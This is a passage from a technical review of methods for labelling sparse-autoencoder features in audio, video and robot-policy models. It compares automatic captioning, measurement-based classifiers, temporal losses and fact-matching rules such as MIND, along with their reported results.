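In this pipeline, the language model can compare only what the captions mention. Suppose four clips of angry people produce captions about a man saying he is fine, a woman asking about a train, and two people discussing money. The language model will probably label the feature as responding to speech. The captioner's input also doesn't show which part of each clip activated the feature.

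In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on each encoder layer of the speech models Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learned from recordings without transcripts. To label the features automatically, they cut out the moments when a feature was active, joined them into two-second pieces, captioned each piece, and had GPT-4o mini merge the captions. This produced labels such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which the dataset's own annotations lacked. But a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" got the label "a man is speaking".

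Aparin and colleagues attribute the errors to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. Joining the pieces of audio can also cause errors, because several people making the same vowel sound in a row may resemble a conversation. The paper reports no overall accuracy for these labels.

They had more success with speech when they used existing annotations. Using 1,000 recordings with transcripts aligned to the sound, they assigned a feature to a phoneme (a basic speech sound) if that phoneme was present more than half the time the feature was active. In the last layer, at least one active feature was assigned to the correct phoneme 92 per cent of the time for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. This test is generous because about 50 features are active at once and only one has to match.

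They also searched for features whose activity matched annotated sounds. Both models had features for laughter, sighs and sneezing, and one HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. Another method averaged spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, around the moments when a feature was active. This revealed two HuBERT features that mark the beginning and end of speech. Looking at these pictures is faster than listening to recordings, but most people would need training to recognise more complicated sounds in them.

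Even a correct label may cover only a small part of a concept. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 features to erase information about a speaker's accent. They contrast this with text models, where removing tens of features can be enough for a concept such as gender. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) likewise found emotion spread over several features. Someone who wants to monitor anger in an audio model may therefore need to find and label many features.

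This also makes it unreliable to turn a word such as "violin" into a vector and give the name to the feature with the closest direction. In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) found that features chosen this way were often inactive on music that matched the word. A detector limited to those features did little better than guessing. The detector improved when they looked for a group of features that together reproduce the concept, a search that takes about 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

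### Measuring instead of describing

Some properties of sound don't need a description because software can measure them. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on networks that compress audio, using about 31 hours of music. They measured the pitch, loudness and timbre of the recordings and divided each quantity into classes, such as the musical note C4. A simple classifier then learned to predict the class from the feature values. Its score for class k is

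s_k = Σ W_kj × f_j + b_k

where f_j is the value of feature j, W_kj is the weight that connects feature j to class k, and b_k is an offset. If a feature has a value of 2 and its weight for C4 is 1.5, it adds 3 to the score for C4. The weights therefore link every feature to every note without a call to an explainer.

| Property | Classes | Accuracy across three networks | Guessing, if classes are equally common |
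|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% | 1.5% |
| Loudness | 20 | 17–63% | 5% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17–46% | 5% |

This method moves nearly all the cost of labelling into F, because the measurements and the classifier serve the whole dictionary. But high accuracy shows only that the features together contain information about pitch. An individual feature could have small weights for many notes, and so have no clear label. The measure of timbre is also crude. Paek and colleagues used the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength, which indicates how bright the sound is, but a violin and a voice can be equally bright. The method can't identify features for laughter or sarcasm unless somebody first finds a way to measure them.

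Measuring pitch with a specialised tool is usually more reliable than asking a model. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five audio-language models with two specialised pitch tools on 28 tasks. The tools averaged 73.2 and 75.2 per cent, while the best model, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.8. But the Qwen model was better at following one voice in a Bach chorale, scoring 46.4 per cent to the better tool's 27.3.

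### Can audio models describe features yet?

Paek and colleagues chose measurement partly because they believed, in October 2025, that audio models could not yet describe features as reliably as language models describe text. Evidence at the time supported this belief. Singh and colleagues had asked 80 people to choose the best label for sets of music clips and rate their confidence. Average confidence was 3.19 out of 5 for labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 3.96 for tags from ready-made audio classifiers.

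AR&D's higher expert rating of 4.29 is not clear evidence of an improvement, because it came from a different model, different sounds and a filtered set of features. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, June 2026) reports a stricter test on features of CosyVoice3, a model that generates speech from text. To label each feature, Gemini 3.0 Pro was given one-second audio clips instead of captions, centred on the moment when the feature was most active. The same Gemini model then used each label to rate new examples, some that activated the feature and some taken from other features.

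The score is the chance that an active example gets a higher rating than an inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.92 for features that respond to text, 0.65 for features that respond to sound, and 0.56 for features that respond to both. One-second clips cost no more to process than short text passages, so the difficulty here is accuracy rather than price. Some of the audio labels were excellent, including those for the consonant "k" and for screaming, so listening directly to the audio can recover the kind of detail the "ba" label lost. The low average could come from poor labels, poor scoring or features with no simple meaning. These causes are hard to separate because the same model wrote the labels and scored them.

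Captioning models have also improved. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that describes speech under 13 headings, including pitch, emotion and tone, and that outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 recordings. In *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026), extra training raised a small model's accuracy at filling gaps in detailed captions from 14.1 to 58.9 per cent, although the model received video as well as sound. Neither result involves features, but both suggest that a newer captioner would give AR&D better captions.

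Other tests show that current models miss changes in sound that most people can hear. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) altered speech clips so that one property, such as volume, pitch or background noise, rose or fell, then asked people and five models which way it had changed. People were right 94.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Kimi-Audio, averaged 51.8 per cent, barely better than chance. An explainer with this weakness could not label a feature for rising pitch, however many clips it received.

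Ryu and Yanaka tested Gemini 3 Flash but not the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which does better on steady differences. In *MRMAD* (2026), a test of damaged audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that did not score well below human listeners. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), Li, Dong and Vesal played models two versions of a recording with an exaggerated difference between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the higher-pitched version every time and the louder one 96 per cent of the time. It picked the version that varied more in loudness only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people. Neither OpenAI model in the test did much better than chance on any of these differences.

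The October 2025 judgement therefore looks too pessimistic for distinct sounds such as alarms, laughter and some consonants, but it still seems right for changes over time and for much of what a voice conveys. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ryu and Yanaka tested Gemini 4, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Li and colleagues also tried combining measurement with a language model. They gave models two recordings of the same person reading the same neutral sentence and asked in which the speaker was more likely to be in pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.4 per cent from the sound alone. It scored 82.2 per cent when the prompt also included text measurements of properties such as loudness and pitch, and 89.4 per cent with the measurements alone. Researchers could give an explainer measurements of its clips too, which would add a little text to the prompt. The benefit might be smaller for features,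 because it disappeared when Li and colleagues used single recordings, and a feature's top clips rarely come from one person reading one sentence.

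## Labelling video features

A label such as "hand pushing an object" describes an event that may last a second or more. The label is accurate only if the feature switches on when the push begins, stays on while the hand moves, and switches off when it stops. Standard dictionaries often lack such a feature because they encode every patch of every frame separately, with no information about the frames before and after.

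### Why features flicker

The table gives the values of three features for one patch in three consecutive frames of a push. These are the values before the TopK step, which keeps only the k largest.

| Feature | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Pushing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Table edge | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With k set to 2, TopK keeps "hand" and "pushing" in frames 1 and 3, but "hand" and "table edge" in frame 2. The recorded values for "pushing" are therefore 0.60, 0 and 0.61, although its value before selection fell by only 0.03.

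An explainer given this clip with the active frames marked could reasonably label the feature as responding to the start and end of a push. Flicker can also keep the clip from reaching the explainer by lowering its score. Faisal and colleagues score sounds by multiplying mean activation by coverage. Under that rule, this clip scores 0.27, but it would score 0.59 if the feature stayed on.

Dokme and Vishwanath measured flicker in the image-trained DINOv2 and also trained dictionaries on the video-trained VideoMAE. Their main dataset was Something-Something v2, in which people perform 174 kinds of small action with everyday objects, such as pushing something from left to right. They also used Kinetics-400, which has 400 kinds of action and more camera movement. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, with up to 64 active on any patch.

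Dokme and Vishwanath measure the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. For DINOv2 on Something-Something v2, the average was 0.435 for the raw activations and 0.277 for the features of a standard dictionary, a drop of 36 per cent. About 95 per cent of the features fell below 0.3, their threshold for coherence.

Smoothing the feature values afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Only one of the three methods tested raised the correlation, and only to 0.280, while the other two lowered it, although the paper states that smoothing improves coherence. All three also destroyed useful information. A simple classifier that identified the action from the feature values was right 19.1 per cent of the time before smoothing and at most 8.2 per cent afterwards.

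### Rewarding stable features

Dokme and Vishwanath had more success when they changed the training. They added a loss that is low when a patch has similar features in neighbouring frames:

L_time = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L_time

Here zᵢ is the list of feature values for patch i, zᵢ′ is the list for the same position in the next frame, and s is the cosine similarity between two lists. The sum over j covers that same position and the other patches in the batch, and N is the number of patches. The number τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar patches from dissimilar ones, and λ sets the weight of stability relative to reconstruction. The full loss also has a small term that revives unused features.

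In the example above, the feature lists for frames 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.69, because only "hand" is active in both. If "pushing" had stayed on in place of "table edge", the similarity would be almost exactly 1. Suppose there is one other patch, with a similarity of 0.5, and τ is 0.1. The loss is then 0.138 with the flicker and 0.007 without it. Without the comparison with other patches, the dictionary could reduce the loss by giving every patch the same features.

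The idea comes from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applied a similar loss to neighbouring tokens of text. That method applies the loss to only one group of features, so the others can still represent details that change from word to word. Dokme and Vishwanath tried a related grouping that also trains the first fifth of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on its own.

| DINOv2 on Something-Something v2 | Frame-to-frame correlation | Variance explained | Actions named correctly |
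|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Standard dictionary | 0.277 | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Temporal loss | 0.299 | 32.0% | 20.2% |
| Temporal loss and grouping, balanced settings | 0.360 | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| Temporal loss and grouping, tuned for stability | 0.462 | 28.1% | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone recovers little of the lost correlation. With grouping and a higher τ, the features become steadier than the raw activations, but the dictionary explains only 28 per cent of the variance. Labels for these features would be easier to apply to a whole event but would describe less of what the network computes. The unexplained variance doesn't seem to matter much for recognising actions, since the classifier does slightly better with this dictionary than with the standard one.

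The loss also relies on each patch showing the same thing from one frame to the next. When a hand moves from one patch to another, the loss rewards similarity between a patch that shows the hand and one that shows the table behind it. Camera movement causes the same mismatch across the whole frame. Tracking objects between frames could help, but it would require another model. On Kinetics-400, the classifier identified 33.3 per cent of actions correctly from raw activations, 28.3 per cent from a standard dictionary and 30.5 per cent from one with the temporal loss.

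Steadiness may not be the right goal for every feature. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that features for concepts in text often activate at scattered positions, and averages activations over a whole span instead. For video, averaging would remove the flicker but could also lose the order of events, as with robot actions.

Another approach is to analyse regions of video that span several frames. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) grouped neighbouring activations into such regions, then clustered similar regions from different videos. In a model that tracks hidden objects, they found concepts for containers and collisions. *EraseSAE* (2026) keeps the dictionary but uses convolutional layers, which process neighbouring positions together. It is designed to remove unwanted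 concepts from models that generate video.

### A score that depends on the judge

A steady feature can still respond to several unrelated things. To check for this, Dokme and Vishwanath used the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score is the average similarity between pairs of examples, weighted by how strongly each pair activates the feature. A network first turns the examples into vectors, and the score depends heavily on the choice of network.

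Dokme and Vishwanath first measured similarity with the same network whose features they were studying. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36, so the network trained on video appeared to have features 2.7 times as interpretable. When they used a separate model, CLIP, to measure similarity for both, both scored about 0.68. The original difference probably came from how the two networks arrange their vectors. If a network places all clips close together, almost any set of clips will score as similar.

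The image results show how large this effect can be. Raw neurons in one CLIP model score 0.01 on average when DINOv2 measures similarity, and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model does. These neurons respond weakly to almost everything, so their score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures. Comparing scores therefore requires subtracting this floor. In one dictionary for the same model, the average feature scores 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with the smaller CLIP model. As a share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, the results are much closer, at 0.18 and 0.25.

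The video comparison has no such floor, which makes the shared score of 0.68 hard to interpret. Something-Something v2 consists largely of hands and objects filmed at close range, so CLIP might rate most of its clips as similar whichever feature selects them. All 12 dictionaries scored between 0.668 and 0.683 with CLIP, and people are unlikely to notice differences this small. When *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* asked people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time overall, but only 56 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

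Monosemanticity scores are therefore weak evidence that features in one medium are easier to explain than in another. The same doubt applies to the gap between image and text scores reported earlier. A fair comparison would need one network that handles both media equally well, and a baseline score for each medium. Tests that predict a feature's activity from its label are easier to compare, because random guessing scores 50 per cent in any medium if half the examples activate the feature. But the results still depend on how well the scorer interprets images or sound.

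### How far the features have labels in words

Dokme and Vishwanath measured coherence and classification but did not score any written labels. They show a few features whose meaning seems clear, including one for flat surfaces and one for a hand pushing something off a table. One measurement suggests that naming features after actions would often fail. For each feature, they counted how many of the eight clips that most strongly activate it showed the same action. Across 50 features from the standard dictionary, the average was 1.36, and the temporal loss raised it only to 1.60. The test is strict because it counts pushing left and pushing right as different actions, so a feature for pushing in general would also score low.

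They also tested how well the features match language by using action descriptions to search for clips. With DINOv2, the top result was correct 4.6 per cent of the time using raw activations and 13.0 per cent using a standard dictionary. The temporal loss raised this only to 13.1 per cent, so steadier features did not noticeably improve the match. The search uses all the features together and doesn't name any of them.

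Tjitrahardja (2026) did write labels by hand in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, a study of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change begins. The dictionary had 16,384 features, with 32 active per patch, and explained 71 per cent of the variance.

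A simple classifier detected the changes somewhat better from the features than from raw activations. The chance that it ranked a clip with a change above one without was 0.751 using the features and 0.702 using raw activations. But the comparison used a single split of the data, and the classifier for the features received 16 times as many numbers, which may have given the features an advantage unrelated to interpretability.

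To find features worth labelling, Tjitrahardja compared each feature's activity in a window of about 1.25 seconds around the marked frame with its activity in the rest of the clip. For each of the ten features that rose most in the window, the study reviewed five clips. Five features received labels:

- manipulation of a nearby object or material
- repositioning of a hand-held object
- a hand approaching an object before contact
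- a hand applying force to an object or material
- downward movement of a hand-held object or tool

The other five were ambiguous. The ten features that fell most in the window were described only as a group, as showing some activity that continued without an abrupt change.

These labels are tentative. In every clip, the feature peaked close to a marked change, so the clips were likely to show hands at work whatever the feature represents. Nobody checked the labels against clips on which the features were inactive, and the reviewer knew how the clips had been chosen. The timing results are also evidence against the idea that the features detect change. A feature that detects change should peak later in clips where the change comes later, but the strongest correlation between the two times was only 0.15. The features may instead respond to the kind of handling that often accompanies a change.

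### Movement may need more than one feature

Direction of movement is also hard to label because it may not correspond to a single direction in the network's activations. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and a newer version of VideoMAE with simulated videos of a rolling ball. They trained a simple classifier to read the ball's direction from the activations, removed the information it used, and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the information ran out, which suggests that the network spreads direction of movement over that many independent directions in its activations.

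Changing only one of these left the decoded direction of movement more than 80 degrees from the target on average, while changing all of them brought the error below half a degree. A person who labelled one relevant feature "moving left" would therefore have described only a small part of how the network represents leftward movement. The experiment didn't use a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary might divide the information differently.

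Individual neurons also respond to a range of directions, and their activity rises and falls smoothly as the ball's direction changes, with each neuron peaking at a different angle. A measured curve would describe such a neuron better than a phrase, much as measured pitch works better than a caption for some audio features. The choice of layer also matters, because direction becomes readable about a third of the way through these networks, and information about physics peaks in the middle layers and weakens towards the output. Dokme and Vishwanath's main results come from the final layer, where movement features may be harder to find.

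### Automatic labels for video

No published work from 2026 seems to have used an explainer and a scorer to label video features automatically. Ferrando and colleagues automated the labelling of features in image encoders, but a blank still image gives a model no movement to describe. The explainer's price is unlikely to be the reason video labels are lacking. At the prices used earlier, Gemini 4 Neon could label all 16,384 features in the V-JEPA dictionary, using five eight-second clips for each, for about $165. A person would need 182 hours to watch the same clips, which would cost about $3,640 at $20 an hour.

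Those labels might be poor, because at the default rate of one frame per second the model would receive only one or two frames from the window around each change. Sending eight frames per second would raise the cost to about $1,100, still less than a third of what a human viewer would cost. Even then, a scorer would need clips that separate the event from its surroundings, such as a hand resting on a cup without pushing it. Kowal and colleagues note that it is unclear in advance which concepts a video contains, and that labelling them densely is difficult even when they are known.

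## Naming features in agents that act

A robot policy outputs numbers that control the movement of an arm and the opening of a gripper, so researchers can't judge the effect of steering it by reading its output, as they can with a language model. Jin and colleagues give this as one reason methods built for text don't transfer easily to robots. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues give another, which is that the policies often join a language-model backbone to a different kind of network that generates the movements.

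Words still help to name features in some parts of a policy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues compared directions inside two policies, OpenVLA and pi-0, with the vectors that stand for words, and found some linked to the speed and direction of movement. Steering along them changed how a robot moved, in simulation and on a real arm. But the method can't be applied to a network that outputs continuous movements, because such a network has no vocabulary to compare with.

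A feature may also represent something that happens later. The policy pi-0.5 plans 50 steps at a time, so a feature may be active because the gripper will close later in the plan. If the camera frame at that moment shows an open gripper above a bowl, the label "gripper above the bowl" fits as well as "gripper will close". To tell which label is right, researchers need episodes in which the gripper reaches the bowl but doesn't close.

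In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) estimated how common forward-looking features are in seven policies. They measured, among other things, how well a feature's activity predicts the robot's next actions. In three ordinary VLAs, they classed at most 1.2 per cent of features as predictive. In LingBot-VA, which generates images of the future before it acts, the share was 53 per cent in the part that handles those images. These figures are rough because they come from a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample.

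### Matching activity to video

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, named features by watching recordings. They averaged all the tokens of a time step into one vector, trained dictionaries on the averages, and then worked in three stages:

1. Take a random episode and plot its 50 to 100 most active features against the camera frames. Short peaks at a grasp or a release suggest a general feature. Steady activity through the whole episode suggests a memorised one.
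2. Look up the ten different episodes in which the feature is most active, and check whether the pattern recurs.
3. Call the feature general if its peaks line up with the same kind of event across episodes, and memorised if its strongest episodes come from one or two scenes. Leave out unclear cases.

Some of the general features are easy to recognise. One activates at each grasp and each placement, so it peaks twice when the robot moves one object and four times when it moves two. Another activates when the gripper is lined up above an object. When Swann and colleagues steered this feature, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Many other features with clear patterns had little effect on the robot or affected it unpredictably.

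In a random sample of 120 features, they judged 95 to be interpretable. That count includes features that respond to a single scene, which have a clear meaning but a narrow one. To estimate how many features are general, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

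where o is the number of times the feature switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it is active at all, a is its average peak value, and r is the average length of a burst as a share of the episode. The averages o, a and r cover only episodes in which the feature is active. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability.

| Policy and recordings | Features classified | General | Share |
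|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |
| pi-0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| pi-0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

DROID consists of real-world recordings. The 2,000 episodes in this sample have 1,545 different instructions, compared with 40 tasks in LIBERO. Swann and colleagues conclude that policies fine-tuned on small, uniform datasets mostly memorise.

The classifier undercounts general features. One LIBERO feature is active at the start of 73 per cent of episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the robot's home position. Its values are o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, so its sum is −1.02 and the classifier gives it a 27 per cent probability of being general. Even a feature that switches on once in every episode gets a sum of about −0.5, unless its peak value is close to 1. The LIBERO classifier therefore misses almost any general feature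 that switches on only once per episode. Swann and colleagues discuss the home-position case and agree that their counts are probably too low.

Watching video is also slow. If a person watches ten ten-second episodes for each feature, viewing all 7,175 features of pi-0.5 on LIBERO takes about 200 hours, or $4,000 at $20 an hour, not counting time to think.

### Choosing a name from recorded facts

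In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND, a method that needs neither a viewer nor an explainer. They list the possible names before looking at any activations. Some names describe states, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records at every frame whether each one is true.

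Let F be the set of positions where a feature is active above some level, and X the set where a fact is true. Then

precision = |F ∩ X| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|

A fact can become the feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05, and the feature is active at least 50 times. Ahmed and colleagues try four thresholds for counting the feature as active, from zero to 30 per cent of its highest value, because weak activity is usually noisier. Of the combinations of fact and threshold that pass, they keep the one with the highest recall.

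Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper is about to close on 800 frames, and that the feature behaves as follows:

| Level | Active frames | Gripper closing next | Precision | Recall | Precision for "gripper near bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 540 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 300 | 279 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 200 | 194 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

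"Gripper near bowl" never reaches a precision of 0.9. "Gripper closing next" does at the 20 and 30 per cent levels, so the feature gets that name at the 20 per cent level, where recall is higher. Ahmed and colleagues then repeat the measurement on episodes not used to choose the name. If the feature is active on 120 new frames, the name can stay if the gripper is about to close on 111 of them, a precision of 0.93, but is dropped if the number is 105, a precision of 0.88. The activity must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

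The scores for text labels treat the label as a prediction of the feature, whereas MIND treats the feature as a prediction of the fact, so the two measures swap places. A label that is too broad therefore gives low recall, and the minimum for recall is only 0.05. A feature that responds only to grasping a bowl by its rim could be named "bowl grasped". In the example, the feature is also inactive on 65 per cent of the frames in which the gripper is about to close, so its inactivity is little evidence that the gripper will stay open.

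A very common fact could pass by chance, since any feature would have a precision of about 0.95 for something that is true 95 per cent of the time. To check for this, Ahmed and colleagues shuffled the facts among the frames, and no name then passed on OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA (a different model from LingBot-VA) or the physical robot.

With the real facts, many names did survive. In each OpenVLA dictionary of 16,384 features, 15 to 31 features kept names for decisions and 13 to 28 kept names for states when the robot started from new positions. Neither the policy's neurons nor the raw numbers in its activations earned a single name. For the other policies, the paper counts the distinct facts that at least one feature could name:

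| Policy and task | Facts named by features | Facts named by raw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 of 74 | 22–29 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 16–23 of 74 | 12–14 |
| pi-0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 per task | 13–16 |
| pi-0.5 backbone, real robot, stove task | 14 | 0 |
| pi-0.5 backbone, real robot, cup task | 6 | 0 |

### Clamping a named feature

A name that survives testing describes when a feature is active, but the policy might not use the feature to move. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA by holding one feature at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached in training (clamping) while the robot kept acting. They counted the steps on which the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for.

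Clamping the matching feature raised the share from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00 for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Clamping other features, or pushing in a random direction, raised the share by at most 0.08 for these 12 concepts. The two exceptions, both features for moving down, raised the share from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54. Combining all the features with that name raised it to 1.00 in both cases, so the policy's decision to move down seems to depend on several features.

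This is strong evidence that OpenVLA acts through the features, although each figure comes from only six to eight starting positions. It is slightly weaker evidence for the naming rule, because some of the 14 features may not have had a surviving name. When no name for a motion had survived, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature that best matched the motion.

In pi-0.5, clamping a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. The name had passed the test on new episodes, so it correctly described when the feature is active. Ahmed and colleagues then calculated how small changes in the activation alter the action. Every direction that predicted a decision, including those they had fitted with labels, pointed against the direction that caused it, so an operator who used the names to correct pi-0.5 would push it the wrong way. Clamping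 a feature loosely associated with −x did move the arm along +x, but the robot then failed every attempt at its task.

### Do the features generalise?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found so much memorisation because of how they built their pipeline. They object that averaging over tokens mixes up separate pieces of information, and that the names come from a person's impression of the episodes they viewed. The second criticism is a little unfair, since Swann and colleagues require a general feature's pattern to recur in further episodes, but they judge this by eye, without a numerical threshold.

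The case against averaging is stronger. At each time step, pi-0.5 has 768 image tokens and far fewer for the instruction, so an average mostly describes the picture. Much of the picture is background that doesn't change during an episode, so averaging probably favours features that respond to scenes. The earlier result from Grant and colleagues is further evidence, since pi-0.5 nearly always failed when it acted on averaged reconstructions, although they averaged action tokens rather than image tokens.

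Swann and colleagues had practical reasons to average. Storing every token from one layer for their DROID sample would take about 3.5 terabytes, while the averages take under 5 gigabytes. They also tried a version with separate tokens for the words, but found it less interpretable, with fewer than ten general features per layer. Even in that version, they merged all the patches of each image, so a small object could not have its own vector.

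*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 52 million token activations from 45,344 episodes. The researchers found features for markers, containers, parts of the robot and the state of the gripper. They suggest that single features can also look narrow because a standard SAE may split a continuous quantity, such as the gripper's position, among several features that each respond to one part of the range. Their alternative gives each feature several dimensions, typically three. In one case, a three-dimensional feature covered both sides of the gripper, while the standard SAE had a separate feature for each side.

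The figures for OpenVLA are closer than the dispute suggests. Swann and colleagues classed 0.4 per cent of its features as general, and features with surviving names for states and decisions also make up at most 0.4 per cent of MIND's OpenVLA dictionaries. MIND finds more of them per layer largely because its dictionaries are eight times as large. The figures for pi-0.5 differ more. MIND's monitor uses 4,425 named features, or about 12 per cent of the six dictionaries, while Swann and colleagues classed 2.6 per cent as general. But MIND's features only had to be given a name, which is a different test from being active in many episodes.

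The share of features classed as memorised varies between studies and between parts of a policy. Mai and colleagues used Swann and colleagues' four statistics plus three more, and classed 64 per cent of the features in pi-0.5's visual stream as memorised. Swann and colleagues found 97 per cent in its backbone. In X-VLA, the share was 99 per cent in the visual stream and 37 per cent in the action stream.

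MIND's test also does not rule out a kind of memorisation. For OpenVLA, the new episodes use new starting positions and one new task, but they come from the same suite, and in two of the three suites all ten tasks share one basic scene. A feature's name could therefore pass the test but be wrong in a different scene.

Grant and colleagues recorded a robot's activations during one task and inserted them while it was attempting another. In simulation, the model pi-0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time. On a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the old position. The inserted activations therefore encoded a location in the workspace rather than the object to reach for. A feature labelled "reaching for the block" might mean "reaching for this spot", and both labels fit the robot's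 behaviour equally well until somebody moves the block.

General features exist, since some features' names still fit in new episodes and clamping those features has consistent effects. It is still unclear how common such features are. A fair comparison would train averaged and separate-token dictionaries on the same recordings, apply one definition of "general" to both, and test the names in scenes the policy has never encountered.

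### What free facts can and cannot name

Robots have an advantage over text and images because a simulator already tracks where every object is, whether the gripper is touching it and which way the arm is moving. A researcher gets these facts for every frame without extra work, and can match features against them without paying for an explainer or watching video. Matching the 3,072 features of one LingBot-VLA dictionary against 74 facts at four levels takes about 900,000 comparisons, which is a small job for a computer.

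Establishing the facts takes more work on a real robot. Ahmed and colleagues combined the arm's joint positions with data from sensors in the hand, a depth camera and two vision models that outline objects. A person checked the results on 30 demonstrations and found no errors. But in three of 11 failed attempts at the stove task, the hand hid the lid from the camera, so nobody could score what had happened to the lid.

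The names are also reasonably stable when a dictionary is retrained. Two OpenVLA dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features, and about three quarters of those had the same name in both. Renaming the rest takes almost no work if the recordings still exist.

But a preset list can't name what nobody thought to put on it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a pi-0.5 feature that activates when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers found it in a small set of their own recordings, and it was also active in DROID episodes with failed grasps. They retrained the policy so that it didn't learn from the moments this feature picked out, which made up 1.4 per cent of the training tokens. The retrained robot still completed ordinary tasks, but when the researchers deliberately closed the gripper too early, it took about 13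 seconds to reopen it instead of 3, according to the paper's table. MIND's list covers grips, contacts, task phases and directions of movement, so its rule would at best have given this feature a name such as "gripper opening next".

Grant and colleagues use a different method but face the same limit. They compare a feature's activity in tasks that involve a concept with its activity in tasks that don't, and multiply the difference by how often the feature is active. They found features for 79 concepts of motion, objects and space, but somebody had to decide which tasks involve each concept.

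*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler agent, a small network that plays a sorting game. The agent has to put shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules, and it learns which rule applies only when the game accepts or rejects a move. The researchers matched features to two recorded facts, the shape and the bucket the agent chose. Features with a precision of at least 0.8 were active on 79 per cent of the decisions for a given shape and on all of those for a given bucket. Combining all the precise features for one bucket into a single detector lowered precision to 0.51, because their separate errors added up.

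One feature in this network is active when the agent opens a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. A label based on the recorded facts would be "circle" or "bucket 1". Tan and colleagues looked at the feature's strongest examples and recognised a strategy of trying out one rule before knowing which applies. A simple labelling rule can name the parts of an action, but in this case a person was needed to recognise its purpose.

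### Agents whose actions are text

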